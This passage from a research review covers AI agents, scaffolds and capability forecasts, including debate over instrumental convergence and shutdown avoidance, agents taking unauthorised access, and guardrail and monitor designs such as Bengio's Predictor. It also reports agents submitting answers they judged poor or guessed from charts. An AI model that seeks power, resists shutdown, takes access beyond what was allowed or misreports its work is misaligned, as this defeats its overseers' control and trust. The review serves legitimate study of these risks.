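Karnofsky and Gwern were each partly right. The agents in the previous section do keep the two steps separate, since the model only writes a tool call and the scaffold controls whether it runs. A planning mode, which shows the user a plan and waits, is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. But the same software becomes an agent in Gwern's sense when the user accepts the plan or changes a setting, and companies have put a lot of work into making that change worthwhile. "Tool" now describes a system's setup, so the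 label gives little protection unless something prevents people, or the agent, from changing that setup.

### Instrumental convergence

The theory of instrumental convergence holds that some things are useful for almost any goal, so capable agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Omohundro, who argued from economics that an efficient system with almost any goal would try to improve itself, protect the goal from changes, gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody had programmed it to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the idea. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives his list as self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom paired the idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have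 almost any final goal. If so, making an AI more intelligent won't by itself give it good aims.

A small example shows why most goals favour survival and open options. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of them. If the agent keeps running, it can bring about any of the three, including the third by doing nothing. If it shuts down, it always gets the third. The agent therefore has no preference about shutdown in the one case out of three where the third outcome is its favourite, and it prefers to keep running in the other two. With 100 outcomes, and shutdown still leading to only one, it prefers to keep running in 99 cases out of 100. It never prefers to shut down.

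Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a general result that if one choice leaves an agent able to do everything another choice would allow, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it than the other. Some resources, such as money or computing power, might improve an agent's chances of achieving any goal. If so, any agent with preferences would choose to have more of them.

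Tarsney notes that the result for survival assumes an agent can stay in operation without giving anything up or closing off any options. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option gives the agent strictly more power, and no one can predict which it will choose without knowing its goals. The thesis is more predictive for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, since that power would let it bring about almost anything.

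Other philosophers have found less convergence or questioned how to define it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also works with randomly chosen desires and finds that rational agents tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their desires. But *The Veto Variable* reports that Gallow puts the odds of self-preservation at no better than even. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its current goals. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument for convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

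In the best-known theorem on the subject, Turner and colleagues (2021) treat shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. They rearrange the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many arrangements favour each choice. Choices that keep more options open usually have more arrangements in their favour, so most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, responds with "Dreamland", which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would choose to enter it. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument about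 shutdown relies on that number.

Thorstad's broader objection is that people don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument that AI agents would cause a catastrophe has to show that they would lack such restraints almost entirely. Thorstad sees little sign of this in language models. When asked to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

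The bank example works because the would-be robber has other values. The two sides disagree about whether an AI agent has such values and whether they still guide it late in a long task. A model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do with tools. On the other hand, developers do not pick goals at random. A theorem about random goals describes what to expect when we know nothing about an agent's goals, and training is meant to make some goals more likely than others.

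A saved password or wider access to files would help with almost any office task, so an agent trained to finish its tasks has a use for them, even if nobody has authorised it to take them. This is enough to make current agents a practical worry, without assuming that they desire survival or will cause a catastrophe. Tests and incident reports from 2026 give direct evidence of how often agents take access without authorisation.

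### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) base their case for keeping people in control on ordinary failures, so it doesn't depend on any theory about an agent's goals. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, a program displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it fills in tool calls, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

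Mitchell and colleagues assess these levels against 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. At a middle level, a model's mistake might lead to a poor choice of tool, while at the next level up one error can cause another. Security changes most at the top level. Developers can block certain actions, such as communicating with outsiders, as long as they decide what code an agent can use, but an agent that writes its own code may find unforeseen ways round those limits. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

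The point about code is the strongest part of the case and fits the design of real agents, since an agent with a command line can often do without a tool that its developer has removed. The claim about benefits is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues themselves say that agents become more helpful with each level, and that accurate ones can also become more efficient. Their analysis draws on product descriptions and earlier research, which can identify kinds of harm but can't show how often they happen or whether they outweigh the gains. Supporters of full autonomy hope that very advanced AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. The researchers reply that such an AI should still leave people some control.

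How much the proposal would rule out depends on how full autonomy is defined. The table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs code at the top, which would cover ordinary coding agents, including those that ask a person before each command. Elsewhere, the researchers define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would make a coding agent in a secure sandbox acceptable. A critic could then say that hardly anyone wants what the paper opposes. The best reply is that constraints have to hold against an agent that can write programs, and developers often assume that theirs do without testing them.

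### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose going further and removing agency from the model itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that current training can produce unwanted goals, both by having models imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and by rewarding models for results. The proposed "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain its data and answer questions with probabilities. It could help researchers, check the actions of agents, and assist in the design of more advanced AI. To reduce its influence on events, users could ask it to predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist. An election forecast, for example, would then leave out any effect that publishing it might have on voters.

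In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made the proposal more precise by describing a model called the Predictor. In its training data, most text appears as a record that someone made a statement. A line such as "I must not let them switch me off" would be evidence about the person or machine that wrote it, and the Predictor would learn to explain the line without learning to speak that way. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

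The researchers then prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get harmful actions approved, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among possible Predictors, and nothing in the training favours them. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. The researchers also give requirements for labelling the data, but no finished method.

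A scaffold that runs the Predictor in a loop can create an agent, even though the Predictor itself has no goals. For example, the scaffold could ask the Predictor which action is most likely to lead to a tidy inbox, carry out the top answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues accept this and state that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor this way. They argue that the goal and the rules for acting would be in the scaffold's code, where people can read them, and that the Predictor would also act as a guardrail.

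The guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing, measuring each in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a particular harm. Suppose the inbox agent wants to send a supplier's bank details to a new address, and the Predictor estimates a 2% chance of fraud if the agent sends the email and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. The difference in log-odds is about 3.0, so with a limit of 2 the scaffold would block the email.

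Checking actions one at a time can miss risks that build up. A hundred actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, have a combined chance of about 9.5%, so the guardrail would have to assess whole plans as well as single steps. It also has to check for the right harms. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions the need for an untrusted agent at all if the guardrail supervising it must be as intelligent. One answer is to drop that agent and build the Predictor into a scaffold of its own, as the 2026 design allows, but this brings back an agent, even if a more transparent one.

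Gwern's argument about competition applies here too. A system that learns from the results of its own actions may become more capable than one whose training rules this out, which would tempt developers to choose it even though it is riskier. Bengio and colleagues instead expect that the conditions that make the Predictor accurate will also make it safe. Nobody can measure how the Predictor compares with an ordinary agent until someone trains a full version.

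*AI Safety* (2026) supports the approach and also recommends independent controls. For example, if an agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor can forecast the likely benefits and harms before the scaffold installs it. Testing the patch on an isolated copy of the system might also reveal a fault that the Predictor had no data to foresee.

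## Early estimates and the 2024 forecast, checked against 2026

When a developer adds a tool or a better scaffold to a model, the model usually scores higher on some benchmark. These gains are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a maths test may be worth much more or much less than ten extra points on a general-knowledge quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. They calculated their estimates from other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of their own. Aschenbrenner's forecast of June 2024 rests on the same kind of evidence, and enough time has passed to check most of the forecast.

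### Measuring an improvement in training compute

Davidson and colleagues call their unit the compute-equivalent gain. Working it out takes four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and record its score on a benchmark.
2. Add the enhancement and record the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the new score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

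Toolformer, the model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, makes a good example. It has 6.7 billion parameters and took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and no tools, took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on benchmarks for facts, maths and dates, so its gain on those is more than

3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 20.

The true figure could be higher, because the comparison shows that GPT-3 was too small to match Toolformer, but not how big a model without tools would have to be. On other question-answering benchmarks, Toolformer beat a model trained with about seven times its compute, so the gain there is above 7. It didn't improve significantly in translation, even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there is 1, meaning no gain. Teaching the model to use its tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original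 training.

Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for about a dozen other techniques, including these three:

| Enhancement | How it works | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | The model writes out its steps before answering | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent | The model tries several actions at each step, looks at the results and explores the most promising | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
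| Verification | A second model rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | Above 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% of the original | 200 times |

LATS makes up to 80 model calls because it considers five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice for each option (5 × 8 × 2 = 80). GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. The gain of 10 is uncertain because it depends on the ratio of the two models' training compute. OpenAI has not disclosed either figure, so the ratio comes from outside estimates.

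Most of these figures are lower bounds, but they may not be cautious. When a paper allowed several comparisons on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the one with the highest gain. The researchers behind each method may also have favoured benchmarks on which it did well. Some of the large models were easy to beat. For example, PaLM-540B, the biggest model in the chain-of-thought comparison, had too little training for its size.

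Davidson and colleagues therefore re-estimated the gain from chain of thought with a newer family of models. On seven of eight datasets, it was only 1.2 to 2. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The new datasets contained less maths, which probably explains part of the drop, but the earlier estimate of above 9 still overstates the gain from chain of thought in general.

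No amount of extra training would let a chatbot without tools archive an email, so the inbox agent's gain on that task has no meaningful value. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many scaffolds. Multiplying the gains from chain of thought, LATS and verification would give at least 9 × 10 × 26 = 2,340, but this may overstate their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each new enhancement adds less when several are used on the same task.

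The estimates do support the rougher conclusion that, on some tasks, a cheap addition improved a model as much as a training run at least five times larger would have. A test before release could therefore understate what a model will later be able to do, which is why Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer.

### Aschenbrenner's arithmetic

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner counted progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that bigger computers and better algorithms had contributed 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he expected about five more by the end of 2027. Neither total includes unhobbling. He thought its effect was roughly similar in size but too hard to measure on the same scale, so he argued for it using separate examples.

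METR's tests of agents provide one of the best examples. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released after further training completed 20%. Improving that further training and adding tools and a scaffold raised the figure to nearly 40%. The base model was the same throughout, so none of the improvement came from a bigger initial training run. But the last step combined three changes, so the figures don't show how much the scaffold contributed. They also lack the score of a larger base model, which is needed to calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

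Aschenbrenner also converted tokens into human working time. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, which comes to 240,000 tokens a week (100 × 60 × 40). He wrote in 2024 that GPT-4 could make good use of only hundreds of tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of thought. A model that could make good use of millions, an increase of four orders of magnitude, would be like a person working on a problem for months.

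He estimated the benefit of that from a 2021 study of the board game Hex. In the study, a small model could match one trained with ten times the compute if it used about 16 times as much compute (1.2 orders of magnitude) to choose its moves. At that rate, four orders of magnitude of test-time compute would be equivalent to 4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3 orders of magnitude of training compute. Aschenbrenner put the figure at three and compared this very roughly to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

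### Reasons for doubt in 2024

Going from Hex to language models was a big step, and Aschenbrenner stated it as a conditional. Hex has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a program can tell whether a line of play succeeds. It is harder to check whether an inbox is tidy or a research plan is good.

The survey by Davidson and colleagues contained a closer comparison. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, writes many solutions and discards those that fail the example tests in the question. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so 1,000 times as many attempts more than made up for that difference, which isn't far from the rate in Hex. But AlphaCode also had tests to run, so this supports Aschenbrenner's extrapolation only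 for work that a computer can check.

Token counts are also a poor guide to difficulty. At 100 tokens a minute, the 1.4 million tokens in one scaffolded run of QED-Nano, the model that specialises in proofs, would count as almost six weeks of human thought. But much of a long run can consist of separate attempts at the same problem, which is different from following one line of thought for six weeks.

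Aschenbrenner's claim that chain of thought could be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute on maths and reasoning was also hard to reconcile with the newer estimates of 1.2 to 2, although those came mostly from other kinds of question. He acknowledged that models tended to go off course or get stuck when they worked for too long, and that developers might run out of text for training base models. He also acknowledged that unhobbling might not go as far as he hoped, leaving people with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

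### Time horizons

The forecast claim with the most data behind it is that agents would work through long projects on their own. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced a way to track this, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Ordinary benchmarks were becoming too easy too quickly to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7.

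METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the average time of those who succeed. It gives each agent six attempts at every task, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

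P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If b were 1, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours would complete 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

The time horizon does not measure how long an agent can run unattended, since agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. It also does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

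| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last row comes from METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported by The Information and cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The assessment puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth in a year. This fits the table as a whole. Counting a working week as 40 hours, the horizon doubled about four times in the 15 months between the estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-6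 Astra. Growth since Opus 4.6 looks slower, but the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain.

Forecasters who follow this measure have struggled to predict it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra, by then at METR, raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The November figure is at the top of the January range and well below the later guess.

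The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had only 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. By May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November assessment added much longer tasks.

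METR also treats the human times as exact, although some of them are guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, which would turn a 40-hour horizon into 17 hours or 92.

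A straight line on METR's chart can also hide differences in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons was easier to achieve than it looked, but the growth since GPT-5 was not, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans.

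### Is it a remote worker yet?

Aschenbrenner expected unhobbling to produce something like a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027, so his forecast still has a year left. Three of the five limits he identified are largely gone, because models now reason before they answer, use ordinary software and complete tasks that would take a person days.

His other two limits, memory and knowledge of the user's company, are harder to assess. Agents can keep notes and load project files, but METR's time horizons are weak evidence of how well this works, because its tasks are self-contained and don't require an agent to remember last week's work or know how the company does things. METR compares its results with what a new hire or freelance contractor could do. Aschenbrenner used a similar comparison to describe the problem, likening GPT-4 to a clever new employee who had arrived five minutes ago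 and would become useful only after a few weeks of learning the job.

A better test of a remote worker is to give it work that an employer already pays someone to do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant context, use tools and meet the standards that Epoch applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. In an earlier trial that February, AI had failed every task that an Epoch researcher took from his own job. The tasks and scoring were different, so the two results don't make a trend line, but they clearly point to improvement.

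A score of 65% is not the same as doing 65% of a job. If a research article has good charts but a wrong conclusion, someone still has to find the mistake and rewrite it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee. The test's eleven tasks, all from one small research group, are a narrow sample of remote work, and a company with more routine tasks might get better results.

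METR's November assessment found a similar weakness in research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, and a program cannot check the answers. Even on software, METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

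Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning one as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. His assessment is compatible with Epoch's results, because a model can be excellent at most parts of a job and still need an employee to supervise the rest.

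Aschenbrenner was right that chatbots would become agents and about how quickly they would take on longer tasks. But agents still need more supervision than a human colleague does. One reason may be that "onboarding" involves more than access to documents. The inbox agent can read the company's rule to keep invoices for seven years, but an experienced assistant also knows which client will be offended by a late reply.

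### Whether the gains were cheap

Aschenbrenner wrote that unhobbling often took only a fraction of the compute used to train a model in the first place, and this was true in 2023. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed needed less than 1% of the original training compute. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, the additional training used about 0.3%. It improved performance on three benchmarks more than a 130-fold increase in training compute would have, but made little or no difference on many others.

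Those figures exclude labour and the cost of running the model. Using a scaffold like LATS costs about 80 times as much per problem, which is affordable for a few hard questions but not for every email in an inbox.

Developers then greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning, and the extra training was no longer negligible. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) assessed the results. There had been plausible arguments that the increase would produce an eight-hour time horizon by then. Instead, horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with a historical average of about 210. Progress was perhaps 50% faster, without any very large jump. Developers had also trained models much bigger than GPT-4 in the same period, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the acceleration.

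*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that the tenfold annual growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Growth might slow then because a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises a training budget by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the budget 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. In November 2026, METR's figures still showed horizons growing about tenfold a year.

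The spending has also improved some abilities more than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure, which gave models no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Adding a tool to an existing model is still cheap, but training a model to work reliably for days is expensive, and more spending is less certain to help with tasks that have no checkable answer.

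## Controlled comparisons of one model in different scaffolds

The most direct way to measure a scaffold's effect is to run one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and compare the scores. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results look contradictory. METR found that two heavily engineered commercial scaffolds did no better than its own simpler ones. But GPT-5.4's score on a test of scientific code almost doubled when researchers moved the model to a different scaffold.

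### METR's test of commercial scaffolds

METR usually tests models in one of two scaffolds, a plain ReAct loop or the more elaborate Triframe. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions, and several more times to compare the proposals. It then carries out the top-rated action.

Sceptics had asked whether models would have much longer time horizons in Claude Code or Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI tune for their own models. In February 2026, METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To account for chance, it resampled its results at random many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat the ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of these resamples, about what would be expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat the Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, so GPT-5 may have done worse in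 Codex, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain it.

A possible reason, suggested by some of the failures, is that people mostly use these products interactively and check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan but submitted it anyway. A commercial scaffold could be better for a programmer who checks in every few minutes without being better for an agent working alone.

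Time horizons are noisy, so this test could easily have missed a modest improvement. Also, ReAct already gives the model tools, a loop and millions of tokens, so METR was comparing two ways of unhobbling a model. Its result isn't evidence that a model would do as well with no scaffold.

### Leaderboard data

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a very different conclusion using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results that includes many models in more than one scaffold. On most of its benchmarks, researchers ran each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one designed for that benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Prices for a given level of performance typically fall about tenfold a year, so the switch cut costs by as much as roughly two years of progress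 in models would.

They also tested whether the model or the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores. They started with a statistical model that used only the benchmark and the cost of the run, then added either the name of the AI model or the name of the scaffold. Adding the scaffold improved the fit more. But better models usually cost more to run, so adjusting for cost probably removes some of the difference between models. The finding is therefore more about the scores achieved at a given cost than about accuracy alone.

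Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 attempts from the same leaderboard without adjusting for cost. Overall, they couldn't tell whether models or scaffolds made more difference to scores. They did estimate an 84% probability that the effect of scaffolds varies more from task to task than the effect of models. A new scaffold can make an agent better at some tasks and worse at others, leaving its average score about the same.

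This makes it hard to rank models. On a benchmark of web tasks, Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of the model ranking at 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153, because the uncertainty comes from testing so few scaffolds.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that scaffolds often matter more than models. Part of its evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold, a range of 4.9 points. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%, a gain of 9.5 points. However, the paper limits its claim to long tasks and to models of similar ability, which are bound to differ little in their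 scores. If the comparison included a model from two years earlier, the choice of model would matter much more.

### Experiments on GAIA and CORE-Bench

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested the prediction that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. Its author published the prediction before collecting any data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require searching the web, reading files and running code. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

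On the easier questions, the prediction held among Anthropic's models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 percentage points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and only 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest, depended most on its scaffold. It scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive to the scaffold, with gaps of 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

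These figures for the Anthropic models leave out runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus on the harder questions is 14 points instead of 28. The ReAct loop also had different tools from the other scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had almost the same estimated benefit for Opus, so their tools may explain much of the advantage. Structure alone had its clearest effect on Haiku, which answered just 22.6% of the easier questions when it had to plan everything first, far fewer than in either of the other scaffolds.

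Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found even bigger differences on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a particular result. They corrected errors in the benchmark and tested several models on the resulting 39 tasks.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Scaffold from the model's maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
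| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance or to reasoning settings, which varied between scaffolds, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex.

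In one task, according to the logs, the links to the data folder were broken in CORE-Agent, and GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 had a similar problem in CORE-Agent, but it replaced the links and got the right answer. In Codex, GPT-5.4 ran the code, worked out why it crashed, changed one setting and finished. More generally, GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a chart in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent and 1% in Codex. Agents often did this after giving up on the original code, and they were then right only about half the time.

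A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 solved every task in at least one scaffold. A safety tester who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't do almost half of the tasks.

### Testing one part at a time

Most comparisons change the tools, instructions and memory at once. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead started with Mini-SWE-Agent, the scaffold with only a command line, and added one part at a time. They used ProgramBench, which has 200 tasks in which an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one.

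| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| To-do list | Small gain | Small gain |
| General software-engineering subagents | Loss | Loss |
| Shortening the context | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All of these, plus instructions loaded when needed | +7.4 | +6.2 |

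File tools helped even though a model can read and edit files from the command line. Tested separately, file tools and specialised subagents raised Qwen's score by a combined 10.5 points, but the full scaffold raised it by only 7.4.

The specialised subagents seem to have helped partly by making the agents explore more sensibly. In one task, Qwen tried the original program 133 times in the basic scaffold and passed 25% of the tests. In the full scaffold, it tried the program 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, it tried the program 3 times in the basic scaffold and 45 times in the full one, and its score rose from 62% to 75%.

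Shortening the context cut the tokens sent to Qwen by 54% and to DeepSeek by 77%, but it probably also removed details the models needed later. The inbox agent would have the same problem if shortening its context removed the user's rule about deleting newsletters.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent improve a scaffold. GPT-5.4 started with a single command-line tool and solved 69.7% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. Another copy of the model studied the failures and edited the scaffold, keeping changes that helped and undoing the others. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved 77.0% of the tasks.

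The researchers then tested parts of the finished scaffold separately. The new tools, the long-term memory and the middleware (code that manages the context and helps the agent recover from errors) each improved on the original scaffold. The new system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) made it worse. Barbaste and colleagues cite this experiment to support their own emphasis on tools and memory. However, the experiment covered only one model on one benchmark, and a better prompt might have helped.

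Adding more of a useful part doesn't always help either. When Nadgir and colleagues let GPT-5.4 run one, three, six or nine subagents at a time, its CORE-Bench score stayed between 92% and 97%, a difference of two tasks, with no upward trend. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. A company's report about its own agent is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but extra tools do give a model more descriptions to read and more chances to pick the wrong tool.

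### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, is the clearest recent example of how much a scaffold can matter. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tests every model in a standard scaffold that carries forward only the notes the model saves. It has also tested OpenAI's models with an adapter that preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

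ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. At the "low" reasoning setting, the adapter raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. On games that the model solved both with and without the adapter, runs with it used 49% fewer tokens, so the improvement didn't come from using more tokens. The adapter probably helped because the model no longer had to work out the same things again after each move.

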